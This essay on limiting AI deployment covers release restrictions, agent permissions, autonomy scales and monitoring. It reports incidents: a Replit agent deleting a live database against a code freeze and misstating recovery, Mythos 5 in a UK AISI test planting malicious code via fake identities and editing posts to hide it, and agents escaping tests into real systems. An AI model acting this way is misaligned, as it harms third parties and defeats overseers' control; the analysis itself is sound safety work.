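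Withdrawing a model protects people only from attackers who can't find a substitute. Suppose 1,000 criminals would have used Fable in the way Amazon described, and 950 of them could get the same help from another model. Withdrawing Fable would hinder only the other 50, and every legitimate user would lose access.

The best defence of the order is that the small hole that method exposed might have been an early sign of a larger one. Fable contained the same model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic said had the strongest cyber abilities in the world, and only the safeguards kept the public from using them. David Sacks, an investor who advises President Trump, blamed Anthropic for alarming officials by presenting Mythos as a cyber weapon, but he also said there was some truth in the warnings about its abilities.

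That would justify a short pause to test the safeguards, but it is a weaker reason for an abrupt recall, especially since Anthropic says the order gave no details of the concern. The company accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent legal process based on technical facts. It also warned that every developer's safeguards have narrow jailbreaks, so recalling models over them would stop nearly all new releases.

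The order could take effect within hours because Fable ran on servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled, as Shevlane had recommended for powerful models. By contrast, anyone who had downloaded Kimi K2.7 could have kept using it whatever the government did. A government that relies on withdrawal therefore has the most power over developers that already keep control of their models.

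### GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon

Officials had a less disruptive option by then. In early June, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for the government to vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The scheme was still unfinished on 26 June, when OpenAI announced it was restricting its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the administration's request. ABC News reported that the government had approved about 20 customers to use the model.

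OpenAI said the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and did not cross the company's risk threshold. OpenAI still accepted a phased release because uncertainty remained, particularly about what the model could do with other tools. It expected to widen access within weeks and did not want government approval of customers to become the long-term default.

The two interventions differed mainly in timing. The wider public had not started to depend on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so delaying its release to them did not interrupt anyone's work, whereas Anthropic had to switch off a model that people were already using. Staging a release also leaves more time to look for jailbreaks while few people can exploit them.

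Google released Gemini 4 Argon in stages. It announced the model on 30 September and presented it as a tool for coding, office work and cyber defence (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). Trusted defenders got access first, through Google's Fairwind Program (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). Their version had no cyber guardrails (Kovacs, 2026; Zorz, 2026, *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*). On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu announced that developers, businesses, scientists and consumers could use Argon too.

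Defenders had Argon thirteen days before the public did, which was enough time to find flaws but not to repair many of them. Serious flaws that Mythos Preview found in open-source software took two weeks to patch on average. At that rate, a maintainer who received a report on the first day would typically finish the patch a day after Argon's public release, and users would still have to install it. The early start was therefore useful mainly to organisations that could repair their own software quickly.

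### How long the restrictions lasted

Restrictions on the public versions were short, lasting almost nine months for GPT-2, nine weeks for Mythos Preview and 13 days for Argon. These periods are not strictly comparable, because OpenAI eventually let anyone download GPT-2, while Anthropic and Google kept control of their models and could still block dangerous requests.

The restriction on unguarded access has lasted much longer. Eight months after the first announcement, Anthropic still gives its Mythos models only to vetted organisations. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the latest version shares an underlying model with the public Fable 5.2. Cybersecurity teams and life scientists can apply to use Mythos 5.2, and the company keeps usage records for 30 days by default.

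The vetted group has grown, though. On 6 October, Anthropic reorganised its access for security professionals into three tiers, and teams can apply for the one that suits their work. The tiers cover Mythos and less restricted versions of public models, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Members of Project Glasswing moved to the Specialized Access tier. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) also describes the change as an expansion of vetted access. By the earlier calculation, more members make a leak more likely, although Anthropic can still cut off a user if it finds that someone is abusing that user's access.

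Anthropic had reserved Mythos 5.1 for vetted users, but newer models soon outperformed it on a test of simulated cyberattacks. Anthropic reports scores of 61.7% for Mythos 5.1, 67.6% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off, and 76.3% for Mythos 5.2. Opus 5.5 is on general sale with its safeguards on, so anyone who got past them would have a model that did better on this test than Mythos 5.1.

Rivals seem to have caught up at about the pace Anthropic predicted. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 61% on the same kind of test, close to Mythos 5.1's score, though the two scores come from different sets of tasks. OpenAI also reserves unrestricted access for vetted researchers and partners. If every leading developer restricts its strongest cyber tools, criminals have fewer substitutes and each restriction protects more people. A single developer could undo much of this protection by publishing the weights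 of an equally capable model. Kimi K2.7 could reproduce the simple findings in Amazon's report, but that does not mean it could match Mythos on difficult attacks.

### Use inside the developer

A company may still make heavy use of a model that the public can't use. Anthropic used Mythos Preview for months to scan open-source software, and some partners had it for weeks before the public knew it existed. According to Anthropic, its scientists used Mythos 5 to design proteins and let it work largely by itself for over a week on a genomics project. A release restriction would not have limited the harm if either model had misbehaved during these projects.

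The break-ins at Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal show that harm is possible without a release. Neither Hugging Face nor the Australian government was using the OpenAI agents that broke in. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was not available to the public, but it had internet access.

Withholding a model from release eliminates exposure only if the developer also isolates the model or does not run it. Most release restrictions cover customers. The US order was unusual because it barred Anthropic's own foreign employees from using the two models. Limits on the tools and networks that an internal model can reach are a separate measure.

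### What defenders lost

Restricting a model that finds software flaws also keeps it from people who would fix them. About 200 organisations had access to Mythos by early June, but Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools. Tech Brew pointed out that the Discord group got access to Mythos before CISA, the US government's main cybersecurity agency.

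Small companies probably lost the most, because they have fewer security staff and are less likely to be on a list of critical organisations. But wider access would not have helped everyone equally, since volunteers who maintained open-source software already had more reports than they could handle. Companies that owned their code could act faster. According to Anthropic, they used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Going without the best model for a few months may have left these companies with flaws they could have fixed.

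The June order harmed defenders more directly. Approved partners lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, and those outside the United States lost it for longer. They could still use Anthropic's older models, so their work did not have to stop.

Public models also remain less useful for security work. Anthropic says Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1 block most of it, and the company is still trying to reduce how often they refuse ordinary work on secure code. An honest programmer who is refused is more likely to give up or use another model than to look for a jailbreak, as a skilled criminal might.

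Developers can give defenders some of the benefit without giving them the whole model. In August, Anthropic added Mythos 5 to Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code and suggests repairs (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). The company also set up a $35 million fund for open-source security, which could help with the shortage of people to write patches.

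*Anthropic、Cyber Verification Programを拡張* (三村, 2026), an article on a Japanese security site, reports that the restricted programme had found more than 129,000 verified flaws by October. The figure of 10,000 from May counted only serious flaws, so the two totals may not be comparable. The day after the article appeared, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". Vetting gave defenders a lead of some months over most attackers, but in that time the defenders found flaws faster than they could repair them.

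### Legal bans on particular uses

A law can ban a use regardless of who built the model, whereas a developer's own restrictions cover only its own models. Since 2 February 2025, the EU AI Act has prohibited, among other things, social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, building facial recognition databases by collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras, and using AI to infer emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons. Companies that break these rules risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

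These bans limit where a system can be used. An emotion-recognition system is no more accurate after the ban, and a company may still be able to sell it for other purposes, but employees and pupils should no longer be exposed to it. Regulators don't have to detect each wrong guess about somebody's mood, though they do have to find employers who ignore the ban.

For other sensitive uses, the Act sets conditions instead of a ban. Systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place generally count as high-risk. Their makers must manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs and design the systems so people can oversee them. These duties reduce exposure only if they lead a company to use the system less or to stop it sooner. Otherwise they mostly reduce the hazard or the harm it does.

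The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. In May, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as lifts and toys. Job applicants will therefore still face hiring systems without the Act's full protections for at least another year. The prohibitions stayed in force, and the negotiators added one on systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

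The Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and it generally does not cover research and testing before a system goes on the market. A ban on selling or using a product would not by itself have kept OpenAI's internal agents out of other people's computers.

### Autonomous weapons

International rules for military AI are much less advanced. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. Experts have two years to draft a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), but governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement,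 and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

The decision does not yet restrict any weapon, so it has not reduced anyone's exposure. Its eventual effect will depend on which limits governments accept. In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended that they ban autonomous weapons that target people and limit where and for how long others can operate. It suggested, for example, allowing those others only where no civilians are present. Such a rule would reduce civilians' exposure even if the weapons were no better at telling a bus from a tank, provided commanders knew where the civilians were.

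## What happens to exposure when an AI system has fewer connections and less autonomy?

Release restrictions determine who may use a model. A company running an AI agent, or a laboratory testing one, can also limit what the agent can access and which actions it may take without approval. These limits also work on unreleased models, but they usually reduce the amount of work the agent can do as well as the harm.

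### Seven limits on an email agent

The company with 200 mailboxes could limit its email agent in at least seven ways.

| Limit | How it works | What it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | The agent can open messages and files but cannot change or delete them | What the agent can reach |
| Short list of tools | The agent gets a search function and a drafting function, but no general command line | What the agent can reach |
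| No open internet | The network blocks every connection except those to a few named addresses | What the agent can reach |
| Credentials for the task | The agent's key opens one inbox and expires that evening | What the agent can reach |
| Separate test copy | A new version of the agent practises on copied mail, with no route to the real mailboxes | What the agent can reach |
| Spending cap | The agent stops after spending $50 or sending 100 messages, until an employee lets it continue | What the agent may do alone |
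| Human approval | The agent cannot carry out an irreversible act until an employee agrees | What the agent may do alone |

Exposure depends on the hazard. If the agent can read all 200 mailboxes but not change them, none are exposed to accidental deletion, but all are still exposed to a leak.

An outsider can steal data through an AI agent only if the agent can access private data, reads text from strangers, and can send data out. The programmer Simon Willison called this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. An email agent needs private data to be useful, and strangers can always write to it, so the practical choice is to block the ways it can send data out. Blocking its access to the open internet is not enough if it can still send email, because it could send a stolen file as an attachment.

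An access key that opens one inbox for one day limits both how many mailboxes the agent can reach and how long it can reach them. Using a test copy protects the original emails from deletion, but a copy of real emails can still leak. Made-up emails avoid that problem, although they may be a poorer test.

The spending cap limits how many harmful acts an agent can take, though it does not prevent the first. An agent that starts sending nonsense to customers can reach at most 100 of them before somebody has to step in. Approval can prevent even the first act, but it takes an employee's time, so it makes sense to save it for acts that nobody can undo, such as sending a contract to a competitor. The company can also reduce the number of acts that need approval by making more of them reversible, for example by keeping deleted files for 30 days.

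### Least privilege when a program chooses its own steps

Most of these limits apply the principle of least privilege, which means giving the agent only the access its task requires. The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included it in a list of security principles in 1975. An administrator can apply it fairly precisely to a payroll program, because the code determines which files the program will open. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so nobody can list in advance everything it will need, and administrators tend to respond by granting too much access.

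*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes two ways an agent can end up with more access than it needs. It may have tools that its purpose does not call for, such as a command line when it only needs to read and write files. It may also inherit "ambient authority", meaning the passwords, keys and network access available on the machine where it runs. Any command the agent issues can use these, even if nobody meant to give the agent that access.

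An agent can also reach whatever its tools can reach. Goel gives the example of a coding agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with few permissions. If the agent can start the company's automated process for building and releasing software, it can act through that process, which often has the credentials for live systems. An administrator who looks only at the sandbox will underestimate the exposure.

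A similar problem arises when an agent serves a whole company under a single powerful account. An intern who isn't allowed to open the board's minutes can ask the agent to summarise them. The usual remedy is a token that lets the agent act for the person asking, with only that person's permissions. Goel notes that this requires more infrastructure and can complicate work when the permissions are narrow.

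### Stating where a system is meant to work

Least privilege requires someone to define the task. Makers of self-driving cars do this with an operational design domain, which states the conditions a system is designed for. A domain might cover motorways in dry weather at up to 100 kilometres per hour. The car should stop or hand over control outside those conditions, much as a lane-keeping system can switch off in snow.

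Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, proposed extending the idea to AI in general in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), a paper for the security firm Trail of Bits. Khlaaf notes that a general-purpose model has too many possible uses for anyone to assess all its risks, so she wants assessors to evaluate each intended use against specific requirements, the way aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design.

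Her version of the domain has five categories: the application, the people involved, the routes by which the system takes in data and acts, the protected characteristics of those it affects (such as age or disability), and the assets at stake. For the email agent, the statement might be that it drafts replies to customers for the sales team, reads one shared inbox, sends nothing itself, and does not handle medical or legal letters. An assessor can test that statement much more easily than they can determine whether the model is safe.

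Khlaaf also distinguishes a system's safety from whether it does what its owner wants. A system can fully meet its owner's intentions and still harm other people, so the assessment has to cover harm the system causes within the domain as well as cases where it leaves the domain.

Khlaaf's proposal narrows the assessment but leaves the likelihood of each hazard to future research. It comes from a position paper, with no trial showing that assessors who use a stated domain find more problems. Stating a domain also does not enforce it. If a customer emails a medical letter to the sales inbox, the agent will read it unless something stops it. Permissions can limit which inboxes the agent reads, but keeping it from reading medical letters requires a program that recognises them, which is a form of monitoring.

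Developers of general-purpose agents might fairly object to specifying a complete domain, since they sell the agents precisely for tasks nobody has listed. The objection is weaker for companies that deploy the agents, because they usually have a purpose in mind. Khlaaf intends her method for both developers and these companies.

### Two scales of autonomy

Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by the user's role. When the task is answering a complaint, an operator makes the decisions and asks the agent for help with particular steps. A collaborator shares the planning and writing with the agent. A consultant lets the agent lead and answers its questions about tone or policy. An approver steps in only when the agent needs permission for something risky, such as offering a refund. An observer watches the agent work and can switch it off.

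Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face published a different scale in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). It depends on how much of the program's course the model controls:

1. The model produces text, but the program does the same thing next whatever the text says.
2. The model chooses between paths, for example by sending complaints to one queue and orders to another.
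3. The model chooses which tools to use and what to enter into them.
4. The model decides what to do next and whether to continue.
5. The model writes and runs new code. Mitchell and colleagues call this a fully autonomous agent.

They argue that risks to people grow as people give up control. They examine values including safety, privacy, security and truthfulness, and find that autonomy adds risk to many of them. For instance, a model that invents a fact in a chat misleads one reader, while an agent may act on an invented fact several times before anybody checks. They recall a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported a large Soviet missile attack and people avoided disaster by checking other warning systems. They see benefits at the lower levels of autonomy, but think the benefits of the top level do not justify its risks.

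One reply is that Mitchell's scale combines independence with reach. An agent that writes and runs code on a sealed machine, with made-up data and no network, is at the top level but can damage very little. An agent one level down that can make bank transfers could ruin a company. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) separates the two. Autonomy depends on how somebody configures the agent, while its tools define its "action space", the set of things it can do. On this view, the dangerous agents are those with a large action space and little supervision, wherever they fall on Mitchell's scale.

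Mitchell and colleagues could answer that machines meant to be sealed off are not always secure, as the later attack on Hugging Face showed. That is a good reason not to rely on a single barrier. But coding agents that write and run their own code are now ordinary tools, so a rule against developing them would ban a lot of harmless work. The argument is more persuasive as a case for requiring a person's approval for actions that are both serious and irreversible.

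### How 35 developers limit their agents

In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers at IBM, each from a different product team, who had worked on the risks of agents for customers or staff. Each developer mapped the causes and consequences of one risk their team had tried to reduce, along with the controls against both.

The most common way of restricting the agents themselves was to make them less adaptable. Fifteen developers used fixed sequences of steps, preset responses or limits on the output, and one had turned an agent back into a "predefined workflow". Nine controlled which data and tools the agent could use, and eight limited the tools or narrowed their purposes. Seven required users to confirm or revise what the agent proposed, for example before it ran a command to delete a policy. Five gave the agent easier problems.

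Some of the rules were quite specific. One team had an agent that could read a confidential sales database and use Google Search. The company had not approved Google to receive the data, so the team made sure the agent never used the two together. IBM's security staff had noticed another team's agent because it was trying to find and delete the root folder, which contains everything else on a machine.

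The developers described several drawbacks to these controls. Twelve described a trade-off with the agent's performance, and one said that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued" the product becomes. Twenty-two mentioned the engineering work, which continues after release because the controls need maintenance. Six mentioned the cost of extra computing. Ten said the work competed with business priorities, so a team might build new features first.

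These figures include only the developers who mentioned a control during an hour-long interview, so more may use each one. All the developers worked for one large company and had experience reducing risks, which probably makes them more careful than average. The interviews also cannot show how much harm the limits prevented. Ten of the developers said they lacked good ways to assess the risks.

Lee and colleagues conclude that companies make products more agentic and then reduce the resulting risks by making the products less agentic. This can still make sense, because a fixed workflow that saves an hour a day may be a better product than an autonomous agent that saves two hours but occasionally deletes a folder.

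### A trend towards tools that act

While these developers were narrowing what their agents could do, the wider market was expanding it. Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, collected 177,436 tools that developers published for agents between November 2024 and February 2026. All the tools used the Model Context Protocol, the most common standard for connecting agents to other software. A language model sorted them by whether they read data, analyse it or change something, such as a file, a web page or a bank balance. Human experts who checked samples agreed with this sorting 81% of the time.

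Tools that change something rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the 16 months. For tools from registered companies, the share rose from 21% to 71%. General-purpose tools, such as those that let an agent control a web browser or run any code, grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and nearly all of those downloads included the ability to act. The number of tool bundles that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

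General-purpose tools make least privilege harder to apply. A tool that only transfers cryptocurrency has an obvious risk, and a company can allow or forbid it. A browser can download a report, buy a flight or install malicious software, so allowing it for one of these uses also allows the others. To prevent harmful uses, the company has to control what the agent does with the browser or ask a person to review many ordinary steps.

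Downloads are an imperfect measure of use because they count installations, not what agents did afterwards. Stein could match only 3,854 of 19,388 bundles to download figures, and the count assumes that whoever installs a bundle uses every tool in it. The data leaves out private tools and the ready-made connections inside popular chatbots, and it probably reflects what software developers try out more than what companies run every day. The share more than doubled, so the increase is still clear, but the figures do not mean that agents act without supervision 65% of the time. Stein cites a survey in which 68% of those deploying agents typically let them take no more than ten steps before a person intervened.

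### An experiment with narrower permissions

Few studies have directly measured what limits prevent and what drawbacks they have. Goel ran a small experiment with an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The agent had five tools, for reading files, writing files, running commands, contacting websites and starting an automated pipeline. Goel tested four risky situations, running each ten times with a simple safeguard and ten times without one, for 80 runs in all.

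| Situation | Safeguard | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent has a command line it does not need | Shorter list of tools | 40% → 0% | 70% → 60% |
| A file contains malicious instructions | Filter on the file's content | 90% → 50% | 100% → 100% |
| Passwords are present on the machine | Passwords removed | 100% → 0% | 100% → 100% |
| A script sends secrets out | Check on the script before it runs | 100% → 0% | 100% → 100% |

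Removing the passwords was the clearest success. The agent leaked them in every run when they were present. Removing them made that leak impossible, and the agent still finished its task every time. The filter, which had to recognise malicious text, did much worse and added nearly 54 minutes of running time because the agent kept trying to work around the missing content.

Goel's experiment shows that shortening the list of tools removed unnecessary access, but it doesn't show that this prevented any harm. Goel counted a run as unsafe if the agent used the command line when reading and writing files would have been enough. Taking away the command line makes such runs impossible by definition, and no secrets leaked in this situation even without the safeguard. The loss of usefulness is also uncertain, because the fall from 70% to 60% is a difference of one run.

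Ten runs are also too few to rule out occasional failures. An agent that still misbehaved in a quarter of runs would have about a 6% chance of not misbehaving in any of the ten. Goel presents the experiment as an illustration and does not claim that the rates apply elsewhere.

### The deleted database at Replit

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with an agent from Replit, whose product builds software from users' descriptions. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, telling the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent deleted the application's live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

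The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had permission to delete the database. One of the IBM developers described the same weakness in rules that teams write into an agent's prompt, which "are not really constraints" because the agent can break them. Eight of the 35 raised this risk. Stein also traces accidents of this kind to agents having tools that can take irreversible actions.

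Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced changes. Replit began separating the database an agent uses during development from the live one, so that a mistake during development would destroy only test data. It also worked on a mode in which the agent could discuss and plan without changing the code, and on making it easier to restore data from backups. The separation reduces exposure, the planning mode reduces autonomy, and the backups reduce vulnerability.

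Separate databases would probably have saved Lemkin's records, because the agent was still building the application when it deleted them. But they do not make an agent more careful, and they do not help if a user approves a faulty change and moves it to the live application.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

A year later, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents more access than their task required. It was testing whether models could break into a simulated network and find a protected piece of data. It switched off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks and connected the agents to the open internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the connection let them download tools, as a human attacker would. Such access was standard in the institute's cyber tests at the time, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting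 incident* (2026).

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, some agents used it against real people. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent people malicious files and left public notes offering to work with other agents on the same test. Later agents found the notes and used the accounts it had left behind.

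The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence that the agents' actions caused harm. AISI credits human vigilance for this and admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided.

AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of its 35. The other five models took none in their 44 combined runs. The connection was much the same in every run, so the difference came mainly from the hazard, which varied with the model. A task error in some runs also contributed by leading the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in runs without that error.

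Monitoring ended the incident three days after the agents' activity began. On the morning of 28 July, a security system detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and AISI stopped every run within an hour. AISI had been monitoring its network in general but not the test itself.

Fewer connections would have stopped the attack at the start, depending on exactly what was blocked. A list of approved websites might have included GitHub, because programmers publish many useful tools there. The agents needed to download from GitHub but not to open accounts or post on it, so the network would have had to allow downloads and block the other two.

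AISI paused its most dangerous cyber tests. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its testing, with redesigned tests, tighter control of internet access and monitoring during each test, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Staff now have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default.

Later experiments support that change. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on poor grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. A model's correct answer about a limit is therefore weak evidence that the model will keep to it. AISI (2026) concludes in its account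 of the investigation that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

### How the limits fail

An AI system may still have connections that its operators believe they have removed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but an outside partner had set up the tests wrongly and left them connected. Anthropic's original review missed one of the four incidents. The company then widened the search to 481 million records and found no others as serious. A simple check before each test, such as trying to load a public website from inside it, could have revealed the mistake sooner.

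Errors in the rules are harder to find, because the system works as somebody configured it. A company might stop its email agent from writing to outside addresses but forget to block calendar invitations, which can carry text to anyone. Goel warns that mistakes in access rules can create new weaknesses or stop legitimate work. Some companies use a second AI model to apply the rules, which adds its own errors. Seventeen of the IBM developers worried that their controls were inconsistent, often because the controls relied on language models.

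An agent's permissions also tend to grow. An employee asks the email agent to help with invoices, an administrator connects it to the accounts, and nobody removes the connection when the job is done. If a company gives the agent access to 20 mailboxes, adds five a month and never removes any, the agent can reach 80 after a year. If credentials expire, somebody has to decide each time whether to renew the access. AISI's case was slightly different, because the permission stayed the same while the models became more capable. The institute had once judged the risk of internet access acceptable, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

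Agents may also increasingly expand what they can do by writing their own tools. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 62% of the new tool bundles that developers published in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025. People still decide to publish and install most of these tools. If an agent wrote a tool whenever it needed one, administrators would have no fixed list to approve.

Human approval has a problem much like alarm fatigue. Suppose the email agent asks for approval 300 times a day and each request takes 20 seconds to judge properly. That adds up to 100 minutes of dull work. An employee who spends two seconds on each request will finish in 10 minutes but notice very little. If only messages with attachments need approval, there might be 15 requests a day, which take five minutes to judge properly. Goel warns about the limits of human oversight, as do Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues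 (2026) in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. Neither source measures how often people approve something harmful. Reid and colleagues are concerned with groups of agents, which can overwhelm their supervisors faster than anyone can intervene.

Finally, an agent that can't act can still give bad advice. Stein points out that agents with only reasoning tools can deceive their users. Suppose the email agent has read-only access and, based on a fraudster's message, tells the accounts department that a supplier has changed its bank details. An employee then makes the payment, using permissions the agent lacks. Narrower access does not reduce this exposure, which depends on how many people rely on the agent's answers and for which decisions. To reduce it, the company would have to stop using the agent for payment questions or have staff telephone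 the supplier before changing any bank details.

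## Is limiting deployment a more direct way to reduce exposure than monitoring?

Limiting deployment is usually more direct than monitoring, because it can keep people and systems away from a hazard that nobody has noticed yet. But it isn't always more effective, and it often costs more.

One measure reduces exposure more directly than another if fewer steps have to succeed for it to work. If a company never connects its email agent to the payroll files, the files only have to stay unconnected. If the company connects the files and monitors the agent, the monitor has to be running and recognise a harmful action, a person or program has to decide to stop the agent, and the stop has to take effect in time.

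Regulators of chemical plants make a similar distinction. Under a US Environmental Protection Agency rule, passive measures such as dikes and blast walls work without human, mechanical or other energy input, according to Primatech, a safety consultancy. Active measures such as alarms and gas sensors need energy "to detect and respond to process deviations", according to the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations. A dike around a tank holds back a spill even if nobody knows the tank is leaking. When the agency proposed requiring some plants to consider safer technology, it ranked safer design first, followed by passive, active and then procedural measures, Primatech reports.

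Limits on AI agents vary in how directly they reduce exposure. Keeping a password off the agent's machine prevents the agent from leaking it, with no further action needed. A permission check has to run every time the agent opens a file, but it only compares a name with a list. A rule that the agent must not read legal letters needs a program that recognises them, so it is no more direct than a monitor that blocks actions automatically. Such a monitor is more direct than one that alerts an employee.

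A measure's effectiveness depends on how well each step works, as well as on how direct the measure is. If four steps each succeed 95% of the time and their failures are independent, all four succeed about 81% of the time, which is better than a single step that works 70% of the time.

### A worked comparison

Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a month, and 10 of these are harmful. If a monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and the company stops 80% of those in time, monitoring prevents 7.2 harmful actions a month and leaves 2.8.

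The company could instead return 70% of the agents' work to employees. If harm is spread evenly across the work, 3 harmful actions remain. If it does both, and the monitor works just as well on the remaining actions, 0.84 remain (3 × 0.28).

The table shows how many harmful actions are left each month under different assumptions.

| Situation | Monitoring only | Restriction only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
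| Familiar hazard, harm spread evenly | 2.8 | 3 | 0.84 |
| New hazard that the monitor catches 10% of the time | 9.2 | 3 | 2.76 |
| Familiar hazard, 8 of the 10 harmful actions in the work the agents keep | 2.8 | 8 | 2.24 |

Monitoring does slightly better than limiting deployment when the hazard is familiar and the harm is evenly spread, even though it is less direct. Against a new hazard, monitoring prevents almost nothing, while limiting deployment works as well as it does against a familiar one. The main practical advantage of a direct measure is that nobody has to recognise the hazard for it to work.

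The restriction loses that advantage if it covers work where agents rarely do much damage. For example, the 700,000 actions the company removed might be routine filing, and the 300,000 it kept might be replies to customers. The company would then have given up 70% of the agents' work to prevent 2 harmful actions.

The general formula is

Harmful actions left = harmful actions at the start × (1 − share of harm removed) × (1 − detection rate × share stopped in time)

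With these figures, restriction alone reduces harm more than monitoring alone if it removes more than 72% of the harm, however much of the work it removes. For example, if 8 of the 10 harmful actions fell within 5% of all actions, a limit on only that 5% would leave 2 harmful ones.

The figure of 0.84 for using both measures is correct only if they work independently. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn against assuming this, because safeguards that share infrastructure, information or mistaken assumptions can fail together. A restriction might mostly remove crude mistakes that the monitor would have detected anyway. If the monitor detected only 50% of the remaining harmful actions, 1.8 would be left. But a restriction could also make monitoring more effective, since fewer actions mean fewer false alarms and more time to check each one. If the company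 then stopped 90% of detected actions in time, 0.57 would be left.

The restriction removes 699,993 harmless actions along with the 7 harmful ones. If each harmless action saves the company 10 cents, the restriction costs about $70,000 a month, or $10,000 for each harmful action it prevents. A monitor that costs 1 cent per action would cost $10,000 a month, or about $1,400 for each harmful action prevented, not counting the cost of reviewing its alerts. Monitoring is much cheaper in this case, but the company might still want the restriction if a single harmful action could cost it $1 million.

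### Putting limits in the right place

Setting a limit on deployment requires some knowledge of the hazard. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) try to rely on as little of this knowledge as possible. They work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and they want to prevent people from losing the ability to direct or stop AI systems. Rules based on a model's abilities are hard to write because experts disagree about which abilities would let a system escape control, which smaller abilities make those up, and at what level they become dangerous.

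Stix and colleagues instead propose limiting three things outside the model: its deployment context (what it is for and where it is used), its affordances (such as internet access or an email account), and its permissions (what it may do with those affordances). They argue that governments can use these limits now, largely without settling the disagreement about abilities.

Limiting deployment still leaves some uncertainty, because somebody has to decide which deployments are dangerous. An AI system that transcribes old military documents is much less worrying than one that helps select targets, though both are military uses. But this judgement needs less detailed knowledge than monitoring does. An official can see that a targeting error could be disastrous without knowing what form it will take, whereas a monitor has to recognise the error when it happens.

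Stix and colleagues call a deployment high-stakes if a malfunction could do severe harm and could spread quickly, for example because there is little time to respond. Monitoring is weakest when time is short, so a more direct measure matters most for these deployments. Stix and colleagues would refuse some of them, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards. For the rest, they recommend both limits and close monitoring.

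### Limits and monitors need each other

A company also needs to know when a limit has failed. After OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment, Hugging Face reported their attack to the FBI before it knew who was responsible, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026).

Many companies would have trouble noticing even a simple breach of an agent's permissions. Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *The Integrator Advantage*, cite a survey in which 68% of organisations could not clearly distinguish their AI agents' actions from people's. If an agent opens a forbidden file through an employee's account, the log will show that the employee opened it. Koch and Wellbrock recommend giving each agent its own identity, with revocable credentials.

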